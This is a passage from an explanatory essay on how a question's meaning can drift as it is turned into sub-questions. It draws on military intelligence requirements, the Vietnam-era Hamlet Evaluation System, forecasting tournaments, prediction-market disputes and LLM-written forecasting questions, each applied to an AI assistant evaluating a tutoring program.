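Questions can also suggest needs the user didn't have. "Do you want to focus on struggling readers?" may get a "yes" from a chief who had no such focus in mind. IntentRL's reward might encourage such questions, since a question that states a hidden need outright would probably be very similar to it. The experiment wouldn't reveal this problem, because the simulated user's needs are fixed in advance. OpenAI tells its clarifying model to ask neutrally but also to offer examples where they help. If the fault-tree results apply here, the chief may give too little thought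 to any option missing from those examples. Asking "What would make you stop funding the program?" before offering any options would reduce this risk.

Approval of a plan can be misleading for the same reason. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the proposed plan before the research begins, follow its progress and interrupt to change its focus. These controls make it easy to fix a bad sub-question in the plan, but they are less useful when a sub-question is missing. The chief may approve sensible questions about attendance, scores and parents' satisfaction without noticing that the plan lacks a comparison group, unless the assistant points this out.

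Users also can't confirm needs they don't know they have. Someone who has never heard of restrictions on short-term rentals won't add them to a plan for researching the Asheville market, so the assistant has to supply that question from its own knowledge. Asking the user works best for preferences that only the user can settle, such as which pupils matter most.

### When the user changes their mind

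A report can also differ from the chief's current question because the chief has changed it. Liu and colleagues call this "intent drift". It isn't meaning drift as defined here unless the assistant fails to keep up. They detect it by comparing the conditions in the correct query before and after the user's new message. The user has changed their mind if at least one earlier condition has disappeared:

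S_before ⊄ S_after

Suppose the chief asks about gains in reading. If the chief later says, "Look at mathematics as well," the request has grown but the original condition remains. If the chief says, "Look at mathematics instead," the question has changed, because the chief has dropped the condition about reading.

After a change of this kind, every model dropped or replaced some earlier condition in at least 94.9% of conversations, but only about 45% to 55% of the new queries were correct. Liu and colleagues treat the first figure as a measure of how often models recognized the change, which is generous because a model gets credit even if it drops the wrong condition. Models had the most trouble when the user only removed a condition, even though these changes produced the simplest queries.

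The question about coaches shows how a system's error can persist after a user revises the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B both used the coach's own record, but the user meant the team's. When the user then asked for all years instead of 2000 to 2010, both models correctly removed the date limit but still used the coach's record, so their new answers were also wrong.

To distinguish its own drift from the chief's changes of mind, the assistant could record each condition, who introduced it and who removed it. If the comparison group disappears from the plan and the chief never withdrew it, the assistant caused the drift. The record also has to separate the chief's statements from the assistant's assumptions. Suppose the report covers all enrolled pupils, and the chief objects, "I meant the struggling readers." If "everyone enrolled" is recorded as the assistant's assumption,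 the chief is correcting a misreading. If the chief chose it before the research began, the chief has changed the question, and the first report may still be a good answer to the old one.

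## Intelligence requirements in practice

Military intelligence staffs have to turn a commander's broad questions into instructions for patrols, drones and radio interceptors, so they keep a record of who asked for what. They log each question when it arrives and track it until someone answers it, merges it with another or drops it. The U.S. Army's *Plan Requirements and Assess Collection* (2014), a manual for intelligence and operations staffs, describes the whole procedure. The 2021 edition has the same main levels.

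### From a decision to a collection task

The procedure starts with a decision the commander expects to make. The commander approves a short list of priority intelligence requirements, the questions about the enemy or the surroundings that matter most to the operation. Staff divide each question into groups and then into indicators, which are observable signs of what an adversary can do or intends to do. From these they write specific information requirements, each naming an activity, a place and a time, so a particular patrol or sensor can look for that activity. The last step is a collection task, an order to collect the information.

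| Level | Army example | Tutoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which village to search (due noon on Friday) | Whether to renew funding (due May 1) |
| Priority intelligence requirement | Which armed cells are carrying out the attacks that destabilize the area? | Did enrolled pupils who began the year behind gain more in reading than similar pupils? |
| Group | Where do the cells' leaders and helpers operate in villages X, Y and Z? | How much did each set of pupils gain? |
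| Indicator | Someone rents a house but nobody lives in it | Enrolled pupils' scores rise more on the same reading test |
| Specific information requirement | Do vehicles stop at the empty house in village X between midnight and 4 a.m. this week? | What did each of these pupils score in September and in April? |
| Collection task | A patrol watches the house and reports by 8 p.m. on Thursday | The assistant requests the scores from the school district by April 20 |

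(The priority requirement, group and indicator in the Army column come from the manual. The other entries are invented.)

The patrol sees only a small piece of the problem, and factored cognition carries the same risk. The manual reduces this risk by requiring staff to state who needs each answer and by when, and what to look for, where, and why. A patrol that knows why it is watching the house might mention that the visitors are unloading furniture.

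An empty rented house proves little, since the tenant may just be storing tools there. According to the U.S. Army manual, one indicator is usually not enough, and analysts have to combine several. The manual shows how with a sample worksheet, which lists three plans an enemy force might follow and what observers would see in different places under each.

| Where observers watch | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
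|---|---|---|---|
| Route Packers | A company, then two battalions | A platoon, then a company | A platoon, then a company |
| Route Niners | A platoon, then a company | A company, then three battalions | A platoon, then a company |

(A company contains several platoons, and a battalion contains several companies.) Observers on Route Packers could recognize only plan 1, and observers on Route Niners could recognize only plan 2. Each plan produces a different pair of reports, though, so answering both questions shows which plan the enemy is following, but only if it is one of the three.

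### Why each question needs a decision and a deadline

*Developing Priority Intelligence Requirements*, an appendix to an older Army manual, shows how a decision can narrow a question. An engineer planning how much breaching equipment a brigade needs asks what kind of obstacles it will encounter at its objective. The enemy could use any of four types, but only type C would change the engineer's usual mix of equipment. So the engineer asks only whether the enemy will use type C there, and the staff look for signs of it. In the value-of-information calculation, learning which of the other three types the enemy has chosen has no value for this decision.

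The narrower question is easier to answer but less useful for other decisions. If the brigade loses some of its usual equipment, the differences between the other three types may begin to matter, and the answer "not type C" won't help the engineer choose. A question tied to a decision therefore needs review whenever the plan changes.

The appendix also answers two objections. The first is that specific questions make the list too long. The appendix replies that a vague question containing four questions takes about as much collection work as four specific ones, so splitting it adds little work. The second is that some questions, such as whether the enemy will use chemical weapons, matter without any linked decision. The appendix replies that if such a question really matters, the staff should work out what the command would do about the answer, such as moving supply routes or sending out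 decontamination units.

An assistant could ask the chief, "What would you do differently if attendance had fallen?" If the answer is "nothing", attendance doesn't belong among the main questions. If the chief would pay for buses, the question belongs on the list, but as one that informs a decision about transport.

A decision also gives each question a deadline, which the Army calls the "latest time information is of value". Staff find it by working backward from the decision. In the example above, the commander must choose a village by noon on Friday. If the commander needs 4 hours to decide and analysts need 12 hours to process and deliver the information, the patrol has to report by 8 p.m. on Thursday. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (2013), which covers all the US armed services, likewise states that answers should arrive in time to influence the decision they support.

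Deadlines can change which sub-question is best. Suppose the most accurate reading test produces results in June, but the chief must decide by May 1. The assistant should use the rougher April test for this decision and save the June results for next year's.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Priority Intelligence Requirements (PIRs)* (2022) reports that many intelligence officers struggle to use PIRs to collect information and inform decisions.

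Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025), in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps*, describe some of the reasons. Priority requirements are often too broad to guide daily work, and even indicators aren't specific enough to direct a sensor. Headquarters also tend to give the whole job to one section, which may lack the planners who best understand the commander's coming decisions or the specialists who know what each kind of source can detect. The results include duplicated work, outdated questions and more information than anyone can use.

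Cline and colleagues recommend dividing the work by level. Planners would help link the main questions to decisions, a central group of analysts would write the questions and indicators, and specialists would help write the specific requirements. This division also addresses a weakness of AI assistants. A model that writes every level itself may be able to search for evaluations of tutoring but lack information about what the city council will vote on in May.

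A more basic problem is that commanders can't always predict their decisions. Spinuzzi (2007), in *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments*, describes how Colonel Gregory Fontenot took a brigade to Bosnia in December 1995 to help carry out a peace agreement. Fontenot began with questions linked to specific decisions, as doctrine required, but soon gave this up. He found it very hard to anticipate decisions or to know when answers would arrive, and technical sensors could no longer answer many of his questions. He began asking about the local population, economy and culture, and asked "questions to determine how effective we were."

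Fontenot still made important decisions every day, but they were rarely the ones he had planned for. Spinuzzi argues that the Army developed its rules for conventional battles, which involve fewer and more predictable decisions. In a long and uncertain operation, a commander's questions should focus first on assessing progress and then on expected decisions.

Spinuzzi also doubts that a short list can protect a commander from information overload. Experienced decision makers notice patterns by looking through varied information, and a strict list would hide much of it from them. This argument is plausible but untested, since it draws on the history of Army doctrine, research on expert decisions and the experience of officers like Fontenot.

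"Is the new tutoring program working?" partly resembles both kinds of operation. The chief has a known decision with a date, which should determine most of the sub-questions. But the chief may also want a general sense of how the program is going, which an assistant would fail to provide if it deleted every question not linked to a decision. A few open questions, such as what tutors and teachers have noticed, could reveal a problem nobody had planned for.

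### Colby's Key Intelligence Questions

In 1973, William Colby, who headed the CIA and coordinated the other US intelligence agencies, tried to guide all of them with one list of questions. Marchio (2026) describes the effort in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, using declassified records. Colby wanted to replace a huge paperwork exercise with "a simple set of general questions about the key problems". In the CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974*, Colby explained that the questions would guide collection and analysis. He added that an evaluation would measure how well each agency helped answer them, and that the results would influence future budgets.

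By January 1974 the list had grown to 72 questions on 31 topics, even though the staff had left out many proposed additions. Colby's deputy, Daniel Graham, warned that there were more questions than anyone could evaluate that year. The list for the next fiscal year included very broad questions, such as what objectives the Soviet Union had for its strategic weapons and how it justified them, as well as precise ones, such as how accurate four new Soviet missiles were.

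National Intelligence Officers, rather than the senior officials who would use the answers, wrote most of the questions. The officers were a new group of experts who each covered a region or subject for Colby. George Carver, who led them, said the National Security Council staff would ideally draft the questions. In practice, the officers tried to anticipate what the users needed, because Carver thought cabinet-level officials were too busy to take part directly.

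Colby first tested the evaluation on a small set of questions. According to the CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions Evaluation Process (KEP)*, the responsible officer assessed what was known about each question before agencies added their plans for reports and collection. A second report then recorded what they had learned. Across 11 questions, the pilot identified 49 gaps in information. Agencies made 170 commitments to produce analysis, but the process didn't appear to prompt any new ones. They may have listed work they were already planning.

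Participants also disagreed about how specific the questions should be. Some wanted broad questions that covered the full range of intelligence work, while others wanted narrow ones that would allow detailed analysis of costs. The compromise for the next year was to keep the main questions broad and write sub-questions where needed.

That second evaluation reached Colby in January 1976, more than six months after the fiscal year it covered had ended. It concluded that agencies had satisfactorily answered about two-thirds of the questions. However, the figure relied partly on the officers' subjective judgments, and the report called it "almost impossible" to measure how well the agencies had performed.

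An assistant secretary of defense, Albert Hall, had already complained that the officers were evaluating their own work and that users were too little involved. Carver replied that the officers were evaluating the agencies, not themselves, and that they consulted users continually. But the officers had also written the questions. If they had misunderstood what a user wanted, they could have rated an answer to the wrong question as satisfactory. The evaluation form covered users' satisfaction, but the officers filled in that part too.

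The program ended soon after Colby left office in January 1976. At a meeting that July, the officers agreed that it had failed as a way to set priorities and allocate resources, and that the evaluation "should be interred with a stake through its heart." Marchio blames the paperwork, the constantly changing guidance and the agencies' fear that poor results would lead to budget cuts. He also credits the program with preparing the way for later reforms. From 2010, another intelligence chief, James Clapper, created new key questions but without an evaluation as ambitious as Colby's.

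The failure shows how a shared list of questions can lose its original purpose. Colby wanted a few simple questions to focus attention, but writing them and evaluating the answers took up most of the officers' effort in 1974 and 1975. The failure doesn't show that a shared list is a bad idea, since Colby introduced the list, the evaluation and the threat to budgets together.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

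During the Vietnam War, US officials wanted to know whether pacification was working. Pacification was the effort to secure the countryside and build support for the South Vietnamese government. In January 1967, at the request of the US secretary of defense, officials in Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System. Every month, the American adviser in each district rated every hamlet there on a standard form. Some items covered security, such as enemy attacks and the hamlet's defenses, and others covered development, such as medical care, schools and public works. Staff in Saigon compiled the ratings by computer.

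In *Sensing, Territory, Population*, the geographer Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors" because the system turned what they saw of hamlet life into machine-readable data. The system used a long list of sub-questions with letter grades for answers, much like a modern rubric.

The Army hired a contractor to test the system, and *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reported the results. The study tested whether different observers would rate a hamlet similarly (reliability), but not whether the ratings measured pacification (validity), because there was no independent standard of pacification to compare them with.

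The team interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these, Vietnamese students also interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials from 106 hamlets, without telling them about the link to the advisers. The team converted these interviews into ratings on the same scale and added a third set based on its analysts' own reading of the interviews. The table shows how strongly each set correlated with the advisers' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

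| Compared with advisers' ratings | All items | Security items | Development items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Advisers' overall ratings were almost unrelated to those based on interviews with residents. The two were within one letter grade of each other in 68.9% of hamlets, but Pool and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce 66.8%. Agreement was better on security, which advisers and hamlet chiefs apparently understood in similar ways. On development, advisers were considerably more optimistic than the other sources.

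These correlations probably understate the system's reliability, since the interview ratings contained errors of their own. The interviewers also couldn't safely visit the least secure hamlets, and including them would have raised the correlations if observers agree more easily about extreme cases. But the analysts' ratings were based on the same interviews as the other two sets, so the three comparisons aren't independent.

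Pool and colleagues judged the system "basically sound" for tracking the progress of pacification nationally and in individual districts, but not for assessing a particular item in a particular hamlet. They considered it reasonably reliable on security trends and less so on development. They found no sign that advisers inflated their ratings during their tours, and argued that a steady difference between advisers and other sources wouldn't distort trends. That defense is fair if the difference is steady. Averaging many hamlets reduces random mistakes but can't correct a misunderstanding that most advisers share.

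The study found signs of such misunderstandings. Advisers, hamlet chiefs and analysts understood the development items differently, and Pool and colleagues acknowledged that the advisers might be right. They recommended going through the instructions line by line with advisers to remove ambiguous terms. They also recommended changing the form to record the work of private groups. Until then, a clinic or school that the government didn't sponsor might improve a hamlet without improving its rating.

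Pool and colleagues also suggested using an asterisk to mark rating changes that came from an adviser getting to know a hamlet better rather than from a change in the hamlet itself. An AI assistant that updates a report every term could mark changes in definitions the same way, so that the chief doesn't mistake a new definition of "enrolled pupils" for a change in the program.

*Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the system as controversial from the start. Hunt's *New Directions* reports that officials in the Nixon White House considered its findings vague and ambiguous, and realized that the public doubted claims based on its scores.

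Later researchers have viewed the system more favorably. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used the system's data to study killings of civilians and reports that they depended on how much control each side had over an area, as existing theories predicted. Random ratings would have been unlikely to produce this pattern, so it is some evidence that the system measured control. It provides much less evidence about the development items, where the advisers' ratings were weakest.

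Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, proposed a similar system for Afghanistan. Bithorn complained that commanders there relied too heavily on measures of enemy activity and so had a poor idea of whether the campaign was succeeding. A form that also includes schools and clinics at least covers more of what matters.

Even perfectly valid ratings wouldn't have shown that pacification was working, in the sense of causing the improvement. A hamlet might have become safer because enemy troops had left to fight elsewhere. To rule this out, officials would have needed to compare the hamlet with similar ones that the program hadn't reached.

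### What an AI assistant could copy

None of these sources compares commanders who used the Army's procedure with similar commanders who didn't. The manuals describe how staffs should work, and the articles about failures draw partly on training exercises. These articles can show that staffs find the procedure hard to follow, but not how much it helps when they follow it. In each historical case, many things changed at once. Intelligence staffs also rarely get clear scores like those in forecasting tournaments. Decades of use are therefore weak evidence that the procedure preserves a commander's meaning, though several of its safeguards are easy enough to try anyway.

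There is even less evidence about AI. Nobody appears to have published a test of AI-written intelligence requirements. In their 2025 proposals, Cline and colleagues assign all the drafting to human staff and don't mention AI.

An assistant could begin by restating the question for the chief to correct. In the Army, staff usually draft the priority requirements, but only the commander can approve them. Approval is most useful if the two sides also talk. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes how General Scott Miller, while commanding forces in Afghanistan, regularly visited his analysts late at night, often unannounced. Such conversations often produce more specific questions, which staff can use to direct collection. In Colby's program, by contrast, experts guessed what busy officials wanted and then judged whether the officials had received it.

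Close contact with users can also bias an answer. In 1974, senior users of US intelligence asked for more influence over national estimates, the agencies' joint assessments of major issues. The staff who reviewed such estimates suggested that users propose what an estimate should cover, but warned against letting them directly influence its conclusions. An assistant could likewise let the chief help define "working" but keep the chief's hopes from the agents who analyze the scores.

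The assistant could also record, beside each sub-question, the decision it informs, the date of that decision and the answer that would change it. This would help people spot some questions that don't matter to any decision before spending time on them. It would also help them notice a decision that no question addresses, such as whether to spend the money on smaller classes instead. Fontenot's experience suggests allowing a few questions that aren't tied to a decision, labelled as being for general understanding.

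Finally, the assistant could review the list on a schedule and whenever the plan changes. The Army manual tells staff to remove answered questions and add new ones as the situation develops. It also warns that merging similar questions can lose the intent of the originals, and advises recording every merger. An assistant might reasonably merge "Did struggling readers gain more than similar pupils?" with "Did enrolled pupils gain more than similar pupils?" because the wording is similar. With a record of the merger, the chief could still ask for the struggling readers' results separately.

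## Turning policy questions into forecasting questions

Forecasters write each question so that an outsider can later settle it, which gives them clear scores that intelligence staffs rarely get. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Forecasting Tournaments* that someone who predicts an event "might happen" could mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and after a miss can insist that it almost happened or will happen eventually. A precise question with a deadline rules out these excuses, but it may also leave out what the person who asked the original question cared about.

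### Rigor and relevance

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this problem the rigor-relevance trade-off. A question is rigorous if objective evidence can settle it, and relevant if its answer bears on the issue policymakers face. The most relevant questions may take decades to settle, and those that can be settled soon are often of debatable relevance. For example, the chief may want to know whether tutoring will help struggling readers keep up in high school, but nobody can settle that before the funding decision. "Will enrolled pupils' scores rise by April?" is easy to settle, but the answer reveals little about how those pupils will do in high school.

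One response is a question cluster, a set of short-term questions that each bear on the same long-term outcome. Karger and colleagues give the example of AI causing major upheaval in white-collar employment by about 2040. Experts nominated three early warning signs for it in 2015, looking for ones that correlated strongly with the outcome but weakly with one another.

A cluster for the chief's long-term question might ask whether, by June, the struggling readers in the program will have outdone similar pupils in three ways:

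- larger gains on the reading test
- more books borrowed from the school library
- better science grades, which could suffer if tutoring takes pupils out of science lessons

Suppose the chief starts with a 50% probability that tutoring will have the long-term benefit. Each question has a 70% chance of a "yes" if the benefit is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the three answers are otherwise independent, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number.

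| "Yes" answers | Probability of the long-term benefit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 93% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 7% |

If the cluster had instead consisted of three reading tests that always gave the same result, three "yes" answers would raise the probability only to 70%, the same as one would. Clusters therefore need variety, much as Army analysts need several different indicators. But someone has to guess the correlations before the outcome is known, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to check whether people are choosing the indicators well.

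They also propose having groups of accurate forecasters predict one another's forecasts. These predictions can be scored within days, even for questions about 2040. Agreement between the groups may still reflect a shared misconception, as it can among analysts who all learned the same methods.

### From clusters to conditional trees

A conditional tree arranges questions in order and shows how each answer would change the forecasts that follow. In an illustration by Karger and colleagues, the probability of very rapid economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI does well on a programming test by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. A tree that starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series is useless, because the probability of rapid growth is 15% either way.

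Their "evidence ratio" divides the gap between the average forecasts after "yes" and after "no" by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each branch. If forecasters typically differed by 10 points, the programming question would score 35/10 = 3.5 and the baseball question zero. The ratio leaves out the probability of a "yes", which also matters. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise anyone's forecast of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that asking about it will almost certainly teach forecasters nothing.

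In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the approach for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would noticeably change that estimate. In interviews lasting about an hour, the researchers mostly looked for a series of increasingly serious warning signs, such as one by 2030, another by 2050 and a third by 2070.

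The interviewees could leave their ideas imprecise. A separate team turned them into 75 forecasting questions, trying to keep as much of the original intent as possible. For each idea, the team considered several versions of the question and imagined cases in which each would get a misleading "yes" or "no".

### Measuring informativeness

Eight superforecasters gave quick estimates on all 75 questions, about a minute each, and the researchers used these and other ratings to choose a smaller set for closer study. For each question in that set, forecasters estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of extinction given a "yes". From these figures, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove. If U is extinction and c is a "yes" to the question, this is

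share removed = 1 − [P(c) H(U given c) + P(not c) H(U given not c)] / H(U)

Here H measures uncertainty. For an event with probability p, H equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when p is 50%. Unlike the value-of-information calculation for the chief, this formula measures changes in belief and leaves out payoffs.

The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The table shows the superforecasters' average results for the top three new questions and the top two from the platforms.

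| Question | Origin | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with an ineffective global response? | New | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030? | New | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | New | 1.68% |
| Will a research effort to align highly advanced AI succeed? | Platform | 0.28% |
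| Will an AI pass a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030? | Platform | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the platform questions weren't chosen to inform forecasts of extinction, and many of the popular ones interest people for their own sake.

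The sample was also tiny, and single forecasters had a large effect on the top scores. One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of a "yes" on the "shut out" question at 0.5%, but would raise the probability of extinction to 10% after a "yes". By the formula, learning the answer would remove about 25% of this forecaster's uncertainty. Without that forecaster, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

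Some questions removed much more of one group's uncertainty than another's. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a separate panel of 11 concerned experts put it at about 17%. The most informative question for the experts was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack a highly capable AI that also met several tests of alignment. It removed 14.7% of their uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'.

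All these scores depend on what people say they would believe later. McCaslin and colleagues note that there is little evidence that people can forecast so far ahead, or that their conditional forecasts are accurate. Some forecasters' first answers implied that a combination of events was more likely than one of its parts, the same mistake people make in the Linda problem. Researchers can check from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would, but checking the extinction forecasts would take until 2100.

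### What the wording left out

The study is unusually useful for finding drift because it prints each expert's original idea beside the finished question. The idea behind the "shut out" question was a "warning shot", an early disaster that reveals a larger danger. The expert imagined AI locking many people out of control over their own lives and causing significant harm, followed by an inadequate response. The answer to the finished question is "yes" if AI systems cross any of five thresholds. One threshold is keeping at least 1% of a country's population from a substantial part of their money for a year.

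The question doesn't cover how the world responds. If AI systems froze that many accounts and the government then brought in strong safeguards, the answer would still be "yes", even though the expert was worried about a world that fails to react. The question had the highest average score of any 2030 question in both groups, so a question can lose part of its original meaning and still be highly informative.

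Another expert suggested "no progress on AI discourse/regulation by 2030". The finished version requires private investment in AI to be large and growing, and fewer than 70% of people in the median country to say AI has mostly been bad for society. Neither condition concerns regulation, so the answer could be "yes" even if dozens of countries passed strict AI laws.

The wording may even determine whether an event seems to raise or lower the risk. Experts in this study thought extinction would be more likely after the "shut out" warning shot. In an online discussion of the results, Forecasting Research Institute staff said that an overlapping group of concerned participants in another project had considered warning shots that killed many people or caused great damage. That group thought extinction would be less likely afterward, mostly because such events could push society to act. The staff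 suggested that the contrast might be due to the different wording, or to chance, given how few experts answered. If someone asks an assistant whether a "warning shot" would raise the risk, the answer will therefore probably depend on which kind the assistant picks.

### A "yes" that misses the point

Even when everyone agrees on what happened, the official answer to a question can miss what the question was meant to measure. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, calls this a spurious resolution. Its example, adapted from a question used in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, asks whether an incident in the South China Sea will cause loss of human life by 2018. Several countries have competing claims there, and the question was meant to capture the risk of conflict. But the answer would also be "yes" if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat and killed someone.

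The obvious fix is to require a deliberate attack by one country's forces on another's. That would exclude the accident, but judges would then have to establish intent, which governments may dispute. It would also exclude an accidental collision that started a real military crisis. Each fix makes the question match its purpose better in some cases and worse in others, so question writers need to test the new wording on new cases too.

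The guide also describes "trivial pathways", in which the answer depends on something unrelated to the intended uncertainty. The answer to a question about how efficiently the best AI will learn a video game may depend mostly on whether one company builds a new game-playing AI. Similarly, the answer to "Will the city still fund tutoring in two years?" could depend entirely on tax revenue rather than on whether tutoring works.

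### Two disputed bets

Companies that run prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have a strong incentive to write clear rules because money depends on the answer, but disputes still arise. In January 2026, US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year, Quartz reported, and the market's operator, Polymarket, ruled that the raid didn't count as an invasion.

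Polymarket's rules required "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The company read the raid as a mission to capture one man and leave. President Trump had said that the United States would "run" Venezuela, but Polymarket held that this alone didn't make the raid an invasion, since Trump had also mentioned talks with the Venezuelan government. Critics relied on the ordinary meaning of "invade". One trader argued that troops had entered the country, kidnapped its head of state and taken it over, and accused Polymarket of redefining words at will. According to a news report excerpted on Slashdot, the rules also said that "a consensus of credible sources" would settle the question, which doesn't help much when the sources agree on what happened but disagree on whether it was an invasion.

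Both readings have some support, since the title uses an everyday word and the rules define it more narrowly. Which one is useful depends on who is using the forecast, but the market had only one probability. An airline deciding whether to keep its crews out of Caracas would want a raid to count, while an oil company worried that a foreign army will take over its wells would not.

The other dispute was over an exception in the rules. Kalshi, another prediction market, had taken bets on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before March 1, 2026. After he was assassinated shortly before that date, Kalshi applied a "death carveout", a rule that treated death differently from other ways of leaving office. Traders sued for $54 million, accusing the company of using the clause to avoid paying, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian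 leader bets after ‘death carveout’*. They argued that a leader who has been killed has plainly left office. Kalshi said the rules already covered this case. DL News' *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt* reported that Polymarket's equivalent market closed with much less controversy.

A diplomat who wanted to know whether Iran would soon have a new leader would have counted the death as a "yes". Even if Kalshi's exception was clear, it could have made the market a poor source for that diplomat. An assistant that cites a market's probability should read the full rules and tell the principal about any exceptions that matter.

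### Questions written by language models

Language models can now write forecasting questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) began with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents used them to draft 14,073 rough questions, then added precise criteria and deadlines. Other agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could later find the answer. Filtering on these ratings and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine.

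Expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions, accepting 75.2%, calling 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. When the answers were due, another expert tried to settle 100 questions and found three that nobody could settle properly. For two of these, the sources named in the question didn't publish the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions would have to be cancelled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. With only 100 checked, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8.4%.

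None of these checks measured whether a question helped someone make a decision. Bosse and colleagues list relevance to decisions as a desirable but secondary quality, because it depends on who is deciding. They showed that the questions covered serious topics such as regulation, economics and international security, but a question on an important topic can still fail to help anyone choose what to do. The cancellation rate also wouldn't reveal a spurious resolution. The South China Sea question would pass this check, for example, since anyone could settle it after the fishing boat sank.

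The system writes a rough version of each question before the precise one, so the two could be compared to test for drift. However, the filters evaluate only the precise version and don't check whether it still means the same thing as the rough one. One pattern in the results suggests that they should. Many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and the answer was almost always "no" because such institutions move slowly. Someone who wants to know whether a new EU rule is coming learns only that it won't arrive by December 31. The deadline suited the experiment, because the researchers needed answers by the end of the year, but it changed the question from whether the rule would arrive to how soon.

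In a further experiment, an agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Adding this material improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better). The sub-questions also brought additional research, some of it two days newer, so the improvement may not come entirely from splitting the questions. The original questions were already precise, so we can infer little from this gain about what happens with vague ones.

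### Checking a question with the person who asked it

Forecasting records can show whether a question was clear, and conditional forecasts can show whether people expect to learn from the answer. Both give only indirect evidence that the question was the one the principal meant. A question is informative only relative to some larger question, whose meaning may already have drifted. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, counted extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. If the principal mainly fears that people will survive but permanently lose control of their future, a question could score well on informativeness about extinction without addressing that fear.

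Conditional forecasts can give a better clue if they come from the principal. Suppose the chief gives a 50% probability that tutoring is worth renewing, and would raise it to 90% on learning that "struggling readers are really catching up". The assistant turns this into "Will the average reading score of enrolled pupils rise by three points?" A "yes" to that question would raise the chief's probability only to 55%, so the precise version has probably lost something important. In their interviews, McCaslin and colleagues asked experts how much their own rough ideas would change their forecasts. The published informativeness scores come from panels that rated the finished questions, so they don't show how much each expert's estimate changed when the idea was made precise.

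A large change in the chief's forecast would be weaker evidence that the meaning survived, because the chief may already treat rising scores as success through surrogation. The counterexample test can help here, using a case such as scores that rose only because the district switched to an easier exam.
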